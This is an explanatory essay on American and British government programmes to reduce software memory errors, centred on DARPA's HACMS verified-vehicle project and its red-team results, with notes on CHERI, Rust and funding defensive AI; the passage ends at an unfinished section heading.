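# Government programmes to make software secure, and what they imply for funding defensive AI

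## What were these programmes trying to fix, and how can a government steer technology?

Since about 2010, the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom have tried to change how companies build software so that it has fewer flaws for attackers to exploit. They have paid researchers to prove mathematically that programs are correct, helped to pay for a new kind of processor, run a contest for AI systems that repair code, and urged programmers to move away from two of the most widely used programming languages. Much of this effort targeted a single family of mistakes, called memory errors. The results bear on how far a government can steer a technology, and on the newer question of whether it should pay for AI tools that protect computers.

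### What a memory error is

A running program keeps its data in memory, a long row of numbered bytes. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, a program finds its data through pointers, which are the numbers of places in that row. Neither language checks that a pointer leads where the programmer meant it to lead. Two lines of C are enough to show the trouble:

```c
char name[8];                /* room for eight bytes */
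memcpy(name, message, 12);   /* copies twelve bytes into it */
```

The first eight bytes fill the array. The other four overwrite whatever the program stores next to it, and often the program keeps running normally. If `message` came in over the network, a stranger has chosen the contents of four bytes of the program's memory, which might hold a flag that records whether the user is an administrator. A longer overrun can reach the return address, which is where the processor jumps when the current function ends, and an attacker who overwrites it can influence what the computer does next.

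Other kinds of memory error can also help an attacker. A program that reads past the end of an array can leak passwords or keys. In a "use-after-free" error, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, when it may already hold data the attacker supplied. Modern systems make attacks harder, for instance by shuffling the layout of memory so that an attacker has to guess addresses, and a real attack usually combines several steps. Still, *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (2025), a column by twenty-one researchers and engineers, points out that one faulty line among millions can be enough to give an attacker total control of a system. Memory safety is the guarantee that a program reads and writes only the memory it is entitled to use, which rules out these errors.

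### The 70% figure

Officials and engineers often say that about 70% of serious vulnerabilities are memory errors. The figure comes mainly from two sources, which measured slightly different things. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) gives about 70% as the share of memory errors among all the flaws, minor and serious, to which the company assigns a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) each year. *Memory safety*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, gives the same share for 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015. Half of Chrome's memory errors were use-after-free bugs, in which a program uses memory it has already released.

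Both figures describe large bodies of C and C++ code, so they don't apply to software in general. A government guide on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, quotes a more careful estimate from Consumer Reports that memory errors make up roughly 60 to 70% of vulnerabilities in browsers and kernels (the cores of operating systems). The share can also change over time. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell from more than 70% of vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone system, in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025.

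More importantly, 70% is memory errors' share of the flaws that people found and reported, and their share of attacks is much lower. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *Rust Won't Save Us* (Hanley, 2024) traced 20% of the 41 critical flaws added to it between January 2023 and January 2024 to memory errors, and nearly half to dangerous functions that the developer had left open to anyone on the network. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* ranks the weaknesses behind 182 more recent entries. Command injection, where a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system as an instruction, ranks first. Memory errors rank second, third and ninth.

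Many attacks exploit no software flaw and instead use, for example, a stolen password. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, a news report on Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, reports that 31% of breaches began with a vulnerability of any kind, up from 20% a year earlier. Multiplying that by Hanley's figure of one fifth, about 6% of breaches would start with a memory error. This estimate is very crude, because the two samples cover different years and the number of systems a single flaw opens can range from a few to thousands. Still, it suggests that memory errors account for far less of the harm than their 70% share of reported flaws would imply.

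Memory errors are still a reasonable target. Attackers had used every memory error in Hanley's sample before a patch existed, so even a diligent customer had no defence. For a government that worries about spies and saboteurs, such flaws probably matter more than their share of breaches suggests. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes a different pattern in ordinary crime. CISA found that most compromises in the fiscal years 2024 and 2025 came from opportunists who scanned the internet for flaws already on record.

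### Four remedies

Before governments took an interest, software companies already had tools that scan code for mistakes, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes, training courses, and a series of partial defences in compilers and chips. Attackers learned to get round the partial defences, and the rate of memory errors stayed roughly constant for over two decades. The American and British programmes backed four other approaches, and the twelve-byte copy shows how each one works.

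Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the program must and must not do. If the specification requires every write to stay inside its array, the proof fails at the second line of the example, and the programmer learns of the error before anyone runs the code. A proof covers every possible input, which no amount of testing can do, but it covers only what the specification includes. Writing proofs also takes scarce experts a long time. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tried the method on vehicles and drones in its HACMS programme.

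Safer hardware leaves the faulty line in place and stops it when it runs. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the American institute SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which are pointers that carry their own bounds and permissions. The processor checks these every time a capability is used. The capability for `name` covers eight bytes, so an attempt to write a ninth halts the program, which is far better than letting an attacker take it over. CHERI can also divide a program into isolated compartments, so that breaking into one does not give control of the rest. Most old C code needs only small changes to run on such a chip, but getting somebody to make and sell the chip is difficult.

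A memory-safe language, such as Rust, Go or Java, enforces memory safety except in code that the programmer explicitly marks as exempt. A Rust version of the example would either fail to compile or stop at the faulty copy. Using such a language is the most natural remedy for new software, but it is expensive for old software, which somebody must rewrite. It also doesn't prevent other kinds of flaw. For example, Apache RocketMQ, one of the exploited programs on Hanley's list, was vulnerable because its Java code handed an attacker's text to the operating system to execute.

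The last approach is to find and repair flaws automatically. A cyber reasoning system, software that does both without human help, might feed the example program longer and longer messages until it crashes, trace the crash to the copy, and write a patch that checks the length first. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a contest between such systems. They work on existing code and can repair other flaws besides memory errors. But they remove flaws one at a time and don't prevent new ones, so new C code will still contain mistakes.

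### Why firms underinvest

Companies often don't adopt available security remedies without help from the state, and the classic explanation is economic. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weakness does. He later summarised the core problem in *The Threat*: "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure, things break."

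Here Alice is the software maker, and her customers pay to install the patches and to clean up after a break-in. A 2023 guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners calls this burden significant. Some of the loss falls on people who never dealt with her. NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukrainian businesses in 2017, spread around the world and did over $10 billion of damage, according to *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025). Economists call such a cost an externality, and a firm that does not bear it has little reason to prevent it.

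Buyers mostly can't recognise a careful maker, though they might still reward one if they could. Two routers in a shop look the same whatever the quality of their code, so a maker who spends more on safety has trouble charging for it. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* attributes part of the market failure to this missing information, and adds that purchasers don't even have agreed terms for requesting strong memory safety.

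Another obstacle is the billions of lines of C and C++ already in use, which, according to the same column, are probably impossible to replace entirely. While engineers rewrite a working component, they are not building the features that customers ask for, and that lost work can cost a firm more than the rewriting itself. DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the British technology ministry, describes a further difficulty for new hardware. Chip makers will not produce a processor that has no software, and programmers will not write software for it until it exists. The hardware can therefore stall even when both groups act sensibly.

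This account is persuasive, but it can overstate the market failure. Microsoft and Google bear some of the cost of flaws in their own software, and both were working on safer languages voluntarily. Vander Stoep also reports that Android's engineers have to withdraw medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as changes in C++, so the safer language may pay for itself in new code. If that holds elsewhere, the market failure is worst for old code and new chips, and much milder for new software at well-run companies.

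### The levers

A government can steer technology in several ways, which address different obstacles. For example, a research contract can help develop a new chip, but informing buyers requires something else, such as a leaflet.

| Lever | Obstacle it can remove | Programme that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Research contract | No firm will pay to develop the technology | HACMS |
| Prize | The funder does not know which team or method will succeed | AI Cyber Challenge |
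| Co-funded prototype | Chip makers and programmers wait for each other | Digital Security by Design, the British programme behind a CHERI test board |
| Advice | Programmers and buyers do not know what to do or ask for | CISA and NSA guidance on memory-safe languages |
| Purchasing rule | Makers see no demand for security | American security requirements for federal software suppliers |
| Law | Makers do not bear the cost of their flaws | The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which also binds foreign firms that sell there |

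The table is ordered roughly from measures that affect supply to measures that affect demand. Contracts, prizes and prototypes can create a technology, but they don't require anyone to use it. Advice costs little, but nobody has to follow it. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 notice of a guide written with the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, can only encourage organisations to "review this guidance and support adoption". Purchasing rules and laws are binding, but they need a definition that an inspector can check, and a rule that named one product would exclude its rivals. DSIT's study recommends putting "memory safety" into government contracts, with guidance on which technologies meet the standard, so that a supplier could satisfy it with either Rust or CHERI.

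### How to judge a programme

Five questions apply to every case: did the technology work, did it reach a user, is it in ordinary products, did harm fall, and would all this have happened without the programme?

Success on one measure is weak evidence of success on the next. A technology can survive a hostile test, ideally by a red team (specialists hired to attack it), and then never be used. DARPA uses the word "transition" for handing a research result to an organisation that will use it, but that may mean one military laboratory with one prototype. Adoption is a stricter standard, since it requires use in products or systems in ordinary service. Harm is harder to measure than any of these, because the number of reported flaws rises when people search harder. Attackers who lose one way in may also take another, so a fall in memory errors is only limited evidence of a fall in break-ins.

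Additionality is the part of a change that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the public programme. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the evidence is indirect. It includes who moved first, who paid, what similar firms did without support, and what reasons the people involved give. The dates alone show that official advice cannot have started the move to memory-safe languages such as Rust, though it may have hurried some companies along. Microsoft was publicly making the case for Rust, which came out of the browser maker Mozilla, in 2019, and the NSA published its guidance on memory safety in November 2022. For CHERI, the government programmes came first. DSIT's study found that awareness of the design came largely from these programmes, which it said involved 136 companies and an estimated 875 people. That is a fairly strong case for additionality, though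 so far only in awareness.

### Defensive AI and differential technological development

Defensive AI means AI tools meant to help those who protect systems more than those who attack them. Such tools can still help attackers, because a program that finds a flaw for its owner to repair can find the same flaw for a thief. Withers, who recommends research to "differentially promote cyber defense", holds that the balance between attack and defence is not fixed in advance and varies from tool to tool. One of his worries is that the cost of running the best models could favour attackers, since a defender has to search an entire system while an attacker can spend the whole budget on one part of it. A tool that writes and installs repairs should favour the defender more than one that only lists flaws, provided the repairs arrive before the attacks.

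Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He argued that a society may be unable to stop a dangerous technology for good but still have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive, and that it is much better to have the vaccine before the virus. Verified software, CHERI and memory-safe languages fit the policy well because an attacker gains very little from them. Automated flaw-finding and repair fits less well because an attacker can use the flaw-finding alone.

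## What did DARPA's HACMS programme prove about verified software?

DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme from August 2012 to April 2017 to find out whether formal verification could protect real vehicles from hackers. Vehicles were a sensible choice because software had come to control their brakes, steering and engines, often with little protection. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, recall that researchers in 2011 replaced all the software in a car without touching the car. One method of attack used a song that played perfectly on a PC but overflowed an array in the car's CD player. All three writers managed HACMS for DARPA, so they know the programme well but are unlikely to be neutral about it.

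DARPA paid two teams to build secure vehicles and a red team to attack them. The air team consisted of the aerospace companies Rockwell Collins and Boeing, the software firm Galois, the University of Minnesota, and Trustworthy Systems, an Australian research group. The air team had $18 million for four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems' project page, *SMACCM*. The ground team worked on a robot and a heavy military truck. The red team came from Draper Laboratory, Oxford University and Assured Information Security, a company that breaks into computer systems for its clients.

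The air team worked on a hobby quadcopter, whose code every researcher could read, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a ten-metre helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Researchers tried their tools on the quadcopter, and then Boeing's engineers applied them to the helicopter. This was a good way to prepare the method for use outside research, because the people who learned it already worked for a company that might adopt it.

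The main inventions predated the programme. The Australian researchers had published their proof of the seL4 microkernel in 2009, and a French researcher had built CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor). Fisher and colleagues write that these two successes were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. The programme is therefore better evidence about applying verified software than about inventing it.

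### How the air team built its software

*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that began with a model of the whole system. The engineers wrote the model in AADL, a language for describing computers, the programs on them and the connections between them. A model might, for example, connect the camera program to the ground station, so that it can send pictures, but not to the flight controls. The model leaves out how each program works inside, which keeps it small enough to analyse.

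The team then proved properties of the model. A tool called AGREE does this with contracts, in which each component promises a certain behaviour as long as its inputs meet certain assumptions. Let A stand for the assumptions about the outside world, C₁ to Cₙ for the components' contracts, and G for what the whole system should guarantee. AGREE tries to prove

A ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ⇒ G

which means that G holds whenever the assumptions and all the contracts hold. If the proof fails, the tool produces a scenario in which the guarantee breaks. For example, several ground stations with different levels of authority can command the Little Bird, and the team used AGREE to check that it ignores a station without the authority for a given command. Somebody still has to show that each component keeps its contract, and for the smallest components that can mean ordinary testing.

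Next the team wrote the critical components in Ivory, a restricted language created by Galois that compiles to C. Ivory has no pointer arithmetic and every array has a fixed length, so the twelve-byte copy from the previous section is impossible. This guarantees memory safety, but not that a program does the right thing.

Finally, a tool called Trusted Build generated the code that joins the components, along with the operating system's settings, directly from the model. On the mission computer, which communicates with the ground station, the components ran in compartments on the seL4 kernel. The compartments matter because the model only describes which programs should communicate, and the kernel has to block any other communication between them.

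According to *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website, the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code with formal methods. "Formal methods" is a broad term, and for most of this code the guarantee was memory safety, plus a few properties of the whole system. For instance, the team proved that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. Complete proofs of correctness covered far less code, mainly seL4.

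### What the seL4 proof states

A kernel decides which program may use which memory and devices, so an attacker who takes it over controls the whole machine. A microkernel does little more than this and leaves other jobs, such as storing files, to ordinary programs. This keeps the seL4 microkernel to about 10,000 lines of C, small enough for people to verify.

The researchers wrote a specification of what the kernel may do and proved that the C code never does anything else. If B(S) is the set of behaviours that the specification allows and B(K) is the set of behaviours of the actual kernel, the theorem is

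B(K) ⊆ B(S)

Any property shared by every behaviour the specification allows therefore holds for the kernel too. The specification allows no memory errors, so the kernel has none, whatever input an attacker sends it.

This makes the specification very important. In an appendix to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), Klein, Andronick and colleagues, most of whom worked on seL4, print a simplified version of the rule for choosing which program runs next. It amounts to "pick any program that is ready, or idle". The C code for this takes hundreds of lines, and the theorem guarantees that the code obeys the rule. But a kernel that always idled would also obey this simplified rule. A proof can't show that a specification is too loose, so people have to notice that themselves.

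Further theorems concern isolation. The integrity theorem shows that a program can change data only if the system's access policy allows it. Another shows that no program ever gains more authority than the policy gives it, and a third shows that no program can obtain another's data without permission. The third theorem does not cover timing channels, where the time an operation takes reveals a secret.

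Proving all this took much longer than writing the kernel. Fisher and colleagues give two person-years for designing and writing seL4, eleven for proving it correct and nine for improving the proof tools. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of C. Klein and colleagues also count the later proofs and arrive at 18 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. Adding two person-years of development makes 20, compared with six for a similar unverified kernel. They estimate that the strictest level of conventional security certification would have taken more than 45.9 person-years for the same amount of code. Verification therefore seems to take much more work than ordinary development but much less than top-level certification, which very few products go through.

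The theorems also assume that the hardware works as its designers describe and that somebody has configured the system properly. Another proof covers a precise model of the program that sets up the compartments when the computer starts, but it does not yet cover the program's actual code.

How much of seL4 was verified also depended on the processor and the version of the kernel. According to Klein and colleagues, the full set of proofs in 2018 applied to seL4 on ARMv7 chips. For the version with extra support for hosting a second operating system, they list only the proof that the kernel matches its specification. The quadcopter hosted Linux this way, so the isolation theorems probably did not fully cover it. The Little Bird's original mission computer had an x86 chip, for which Klein and colleagues list no proof. If the rebuilt helicopter kept that chip, its kernel had the same design as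 the verified one but had not itself been verified.

### Attacks on the quadcopter and the helicopter

The red team first attacked the original vehicles and compromised them easily. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the Little Bird helicopter was immune, but the red team broke into it within an hour. Cofer and colleagues attribute the breach to configuration and memory problems in third-party components. The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked.

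The programme then ran in three 18-month phases, each ending with another assessment. For these, the red team had the source code and all the design documents, and Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that it took part in the design meetings. Few real attackers know this much. But the rules initially excluded attacks that need physical access to the vehicle, and the hardware was always assumed to be sound.

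After the first phase, the red team spent six weeks trying to disrupt the rebuilt quadcopter by radio, and failed. The next assessment, in 2015, included the Little Bird. The red team again had six weeks and could not break in from outside. DARPA then let it start inside the compartment that held the camera software, with root access (full administrator control), as if it had already broken into the camera's ordinary Linux system. The red team could run any code there, but it could not get out of the compartment or disturb the rest of the aircraft. In one test it attacked the quadcopter in mid-flight and destroyed the camera application, but the drone kept flying normally.

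The attack from inside is much better evidence than the one from outside because it directly tests what seL4's theorems state, that the compartments hold. An attacker who fails to get in from outside may just not have found the right flaw in time.

In February 2017 the Little Bird helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Arizona for a flight test that included two attacks. One came through a USB port used for recording flight data, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). An infected device in the port released a virus, which tried to spread from the recording software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. In the other attack, which simulated a dishonest supplier, malicious software inside the camera tried to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace.

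The camera attack was a serious test because the camera legitimately influences the flight. When it locks on to a point on the ground, the helicopter circles that point. The engineers therefore couldn't cut the link between the camera and the mission software, so the mission software had to check whatever the camera sent. Cofer and colleagues report that the rebuilt helicopter defeated both attacks.

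DARPA also took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, in August 2021. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes this as the first time DARPA had invited all comers, and quotes the agency's Ray Richards as saying none succeeded. This adds only a little to the earlier evidence. The article doesn't give the number of participants or the hours they spent, so it is hard to know how much effort went into the attacks. The quadcopter was also kept from flying for safety reasons.

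### What the red team still found

DARPA and the engineers describe the 2017 flight differently. DARPA writes that the red team failed and that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". Klein and colleagues write in *Communications of the ACM* that the attack "compromised some subsystems" but could not affect safe flight. The two statements are compatible if "hacked" means taking control of the aircraft. For a military customer, however, a surveillance mission may still have failed if the helicopter returns safely but without its pictures.

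DARPA stresses that it was willing to risk the lives of two test pilots on board. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, who was there because the aviation regulator required it and who never touched the controls. According to Cofer and colleagues, a safety pilot on the Little Bird can switch off the autonomous system and take over. The flight showed confidence in the software, but the people aboard were probably not relying on the proofs alone.

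Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report of the red team that attacked the vehicles, praises their "unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack". The red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed in the last phase. The proofs and languages were supposed to exclude these kinds of flaw, so the finding strongly supports the technology.

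The same report states that vulnerabilities remained in the finished vehicles. One aircraft could leave its geofence, the area it was supposed to stay in. A ground vehicle could crash into obstacles because its designers had used a poor model of its braking. People who were not experts in the tools sometimes believed they had stronger guarantees than they did.

The results were worse for communications, where the red team found a critical vulnerability in the final vehicles corresponding to nearly every critical weakness in the original ones. DARPA had decided early on to leave many aspects of communications security out of the programme, so this was not a failure of the proofs. It is still a large gap, because the vehicles are controlled by radio.

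Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt portions of either aircraft. This claim is hard to reconcile with Draper's list, unless Cofer and colleagues exclude flaws that DARPA had placed outside the programme. Some of the communications flaws may also have been in the ground vehicles only. But Draper attributes the geofence violation to an aircraft, and the geofence was new software from HACMS. In their conclusion, Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's praise but omit its list of remaining problems.

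### Why "unhackable" is too strong

Air Force Magazine called the quadcopter's software "unhackable". DARPA's 2025 brochure, *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, says a proof that software does what it should, and nothing it shouldn't, "implies someone cannot hack it". Kathleen Fisher, the programme's first manager, more cautiously described the vehicles as "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks", as quoted in AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*.

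Fisher's version is right, and the geofence shows why the stronger one is wrong. Fisher and colleagues write that the team had proved the Little Bird's geofence software functionally correct, meaning it did everything in its specification. Draper does not name the aircraft that escaped, but it blames specifications that did not match what the designers had in mind. Even a program with a flawless proof can let an aircraft leave its zone if the specification defines the zone or the aircraft's motion badly.

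A proof's assumptions can also be wrong. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, the verified compiler. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in the description of the hardware, both of which the proof had assumed to be correct. The verified middle part of CompCert had none of the errors that the researchers found in every other compiler. I think this is typical of verification, which removes flaws from the code it covers but leaves those in the unverified code and assumptions around it.

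The rebuilt vehicles also faced few attackers. One professional team attacked them for six weeks at a time, and visitors to one convention tried later. A hostile government could spend years attacking a helicopter it wanted to capture. It could also steal an operator's credentials, which the programme's rules did not allow, and Cofer and colleagues see no straightforward defence against that.

The tests also don't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, while the new one checked the credentials on every message, a change a competent engineer could have made without proofs. The original Little Bird ran its mission software as a single block, while the rebuilt one had compartments on seL4. A helicopter with the same compartments on an ordinary kernel might also have survived six weeks. A proof is most valuable against a patient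 attacker who would eventually find a flaw in an ordinary kernel, and a short test can't measure that benefit.

Finally, much of the Little Bird's software had no proof of correctness:

| Part of the Little Bird | Software | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the mission computer | seL4 | Proof that the code meets its specification, on certain processors |
| Communications, encryption and mission manager | Ivory | Memory safety, but no general proof of correctness |
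| Network component | Ordinary C | Careful programming; encryption limits what an intruder could do |
| Camera | Ordinary Linux | None of its own; seL4 confines it |
| Operating system of the flight computer | VxWorks, a commercial product | None of its own; the mission computer shields it from outside contact |

### Refitting an old helicopter

The engineers reply that most of this code does not need a proof. They expected the camera's Linux system to have vulnerabilities, so they designed the helicopter so that an intruder there could do no worse than send false data to the mission manager, which checks it. An attacker who took over the network component could alter or invent messages, but could not pass them off as genuine commands without the encryption keys. Only the kernel and a few small components have to be correct, so engineers can concentrate their effort on those.

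This reply is largely convincing, and the attack from inside the camera compartment supports it. But it depends on the small trusted components being correct, and the encryption component was one of them. The critical flaws the red team found were in communications, where the engineers had mostly assumed security instead of proving it.

Isolation also lets engineers improve an old system without replacing it. The Little Bird's mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. Boeing's engineers first put all of it, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs its own operating system) on seL4. This did not improve security by itself, but it let them split the software into separate virtual machines with limited communication between them. They then rewrote the most critical parts to run directly on seL4 and left the camera software in its virtual machine.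 Finally, they analysed the security of the whole system. The programme's managers compare this process to strengthening an old building against earthquakes.

Boeing's engineers did most of the work, with some help from the researchers, which suggests that a company doesn't need a staff of proof experts to use the method. That matters because there were fewer than 5,000 such experts worldwide, according to a 2006 study that Fisher and colleagues cite. Klein and colleagues estimate that a new system of this kind needs only person-weeks of proof effort, since the proofs of seL4 already exist and tools generate most of the rest. They add that the total cost can be lower than with traditional testing, but they give no figures for the Little Bird. Their person-weeks estimate also leaves out the redesign and rewriting, which are probably the larger expense for an old system.

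Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they had not proved the whole helicopter secure, because the step from the proved parts to the complete system was still an informal argument. The approach also suits only systems whose security follows from keeping a fixed set of parts separate, such as a helicopter with one camera and one flight computer. The benefits shrink if the parts change while the system is running, or if security depends on many large components that all have to be correct.

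## Has verified software spread since HACMS?

Formally verified software now runs in web browsers, cloud services and at least one model of car, but little of it derives from HACMS. The projects based directly on the programme's work are in the American military, and most of the publicly known ones are still tests or pilots.

### Follow-up programmes in the American military

After 2017 DARPA kept funding many of the same people. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025*, the team from Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, led a follow-up programme called CASE on designing security into new systems. The team now leads the INSPECTA project within a newer DARPA programme, PROVERS. Cofer (2024) explains in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* that PROVERS should let engineers who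 are not proof experts build and maintain verified systems. For example, the AGREE tool from HACMS can now check a system's model automatically whenever an engineer submits a change, and it sends an email if the proof fails.

INSPECTA began in March 2024, according to Trustworthy Systems, one of its members. Eighteen months later, *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reported that Collins's software for coordinating several drones had completed a simulated surveillance mission on seL4. The software ran unchanged in a Linux virtual machine. Because seL4's support for multiple processor cores was unfinished, only one core was available, and two of the software's applications did not fit on it and ran elsewhere in the simulation.

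Boeing's engineers took the same first step with the Little Bird about a decade earlier, and that step alone does little for security. INSPECTA may have made the step easier, but the demonstration was not an advance over HACMS.

DARPA's Capstone programme is closer to operational use because it works on equipment the armed forces already use. Each project lasts about 24 months, and DARPA shares the cost with the military service involved. HACMS did not provide figures for how much security the tools add or how much money, time and expertise they take. According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, the new projects will measure both.

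The first Capstone project is on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) explains that a typical software upgrade on an old weapon can need 12 to 18 months of testing. DARPA hopes to shorten this by checking more of the code during development. The Air Force chose the Reaper partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles than elsewhere. That choice makes sense for a first attempt, but a good result may not carry over to harder cases. DARPA announced the project in June 2025, so full results are unlikely before the middle of 2027. DARPA was also planning projects with the Army, the Navy and NASA.

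A smaller scheme, the industry accelerator, gives seed money to makers of verification tools who team up with defence contractors. DARPA called for proposals in September 2025, according to its *Resilient Software Systems (RSS) Accelerator* (2025). In each 18-month project, a red team attacks a military system, the partners apply their tools, and the system is assessed again. Comparing the results will show whether the system improved but, like the HACMS tests, cannot show whether the proofs were responsible. To find that out, DARPA would need to give a comparable team the same time and money to improve a system by conventional means.

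*CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), an article for the US Army, calls the military successes so far "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". One success was a 2024 test in which a red team broke into the system of an MRZR, a light army vehicle, but could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved. All three writers work with or advise DARPA and want the Army to use these methods more, so they had no obvious reason to play down the progress.

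### The claim of over 20 transitions

*Provable Security*, a set of slides by a Pentagon official responsible for software, counts "over 20 successful transitions" of DARPA's technology to acquisition programmes, through which the military buys and upgrades equipment (Shull, 2026). This is the most impressive number, but Shull does not list the transitions, define the term or say how many are in service.

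Handing a tool to an acquisition programme is better than handing it to a laboratory. But the tools vary enormously in what they do, as Shull's own proposal for five levels of assurance illustrates:

| Level | What the contractor delivers |
|---|---|
| 1 | An automatically extracted description of the system's architecture |
| 2 | Descriptions of every valid input at every interface |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety |
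| 4 | Models, with proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | A full specification, with proofs of security against defined threats |

A programme that adopted a level 1 tool would have a better plan of its software but the same flaws, and the adoption could presumably still count as a transition.

The public examples don't establish whether verified software has spread since HACMS. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* reports a contract to apply HACMS technologies in support of US Navy programmes. DARPA mentions successful work on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and writes that many tools have gone to the armed services "for further maturation and operational use", a phrase that covers both unfinished prototypes and working equipment. *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reported that several of the tools had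 reached Pentagon programmes only "in a limited capacity".

Some military uses are probably secret. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* notes that many products built on the kernel cannot be made public. Even so, more than 80 programmes have adopted the Pentagon's newer rules for buying software, according to Shull, so 20 would be modest even if all 20 used verified code. The Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for getting DARPA's research into production, so it evidently thought progress was too slow. The number of systems in ordinary service is unknown and may be much lower than 20.

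Shull also reports that the Pentagon's acquisition office assessed one purchase that used formal methods in 2025 and found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. This would be important if it held generally, since people usually object that proofs are slow and expensive. But Shull does not name the product or say how large the benefits were, and the Pentagon has not yet decided how to compare formal methods with other ways of improving security.

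Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, gave a much bolder estimate of the possible benefit. According to Aviation Week, she said that widespread use could eliminate up to 80 to 90% of the Pentagon's cyber vulnerabilities. This is hard to believe, because a proof about the code does not stop anyone from choosing a weak password. Cofer's 2024 slides quote a report by Congress's auditors, who found that testers could take control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools, partly because of badly managed passwords and unencrypted communications. Tompkins was more convincing about adoption, and admitted that DARPA had not worked out how to "blanket the community" with the method.

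### Verified code in civilian products

Verified software is used much more widely outside the military. The US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes most of the best-known cases. The table also includes a car from the Chinese manufacturer NIO.

| Verified software | Where it is in use | Origin | Link to HACMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFACTS, a tool for air traffic controllers | British airspace, since 2011 | The company Altran UK, using a language from the University of Southampton | None; work began in 2006 |
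| CompCert compiler | Airbus and a few other companies | INRIA, a French public laboratory | HACMS drew on it |
| seL4 kernel | NIO's ONVO L60 car, since 2024 | Australian research | Indirect at most |
| Project Everest's cryptography | Firefox, the Linux kernel, the WireGuard VPN | Microsoft and INRIA, later Carnegie Mellon University | None apparent |
| EverParse, which generates code for reading messages | Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines | An offshoot of Project Everest | None apparent |
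| Authorisation engine | Amazon's cloud, since 2024 | Amazon | None apparent |

Amazon's engine checks whether each request to its cloud services is allowed, more than a billion times a second. Because it replaced a working engine, it had to behave exactly as the old one did. Most earlier projects either built something new or followed a published standard. Amazon's case is therefore more relevant to the old software that most organisations run, although few have Amazon's resources.

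iFACTS shows that size alone does not rule out proof. It has 250,000 lines, about 25 times as many as seL4. The engineers made this manageable by writing it in SPARK, a language that at the time had no true pointers and did not let a program request more memory while running. A tool could then prove more than 150,000 small facts about the code automatically in about three hours. These limits suited air traffic control, where engineers can decide in advance how many aircraft the system must handle. They would not have suited a web browser.

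NIO's car is good evidence that a verified kernel can go into a mass-produced product, but the number of cars with one is easy to overstate. NIO counts over 600,000 vehicles with its SkyOS software, but that includes models from before it introduced the seL4 version in September 2024. QNX, a commercial microkernel that has not been formally verified, is in more than 275 million cars, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026).

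### Why technology companies moved first

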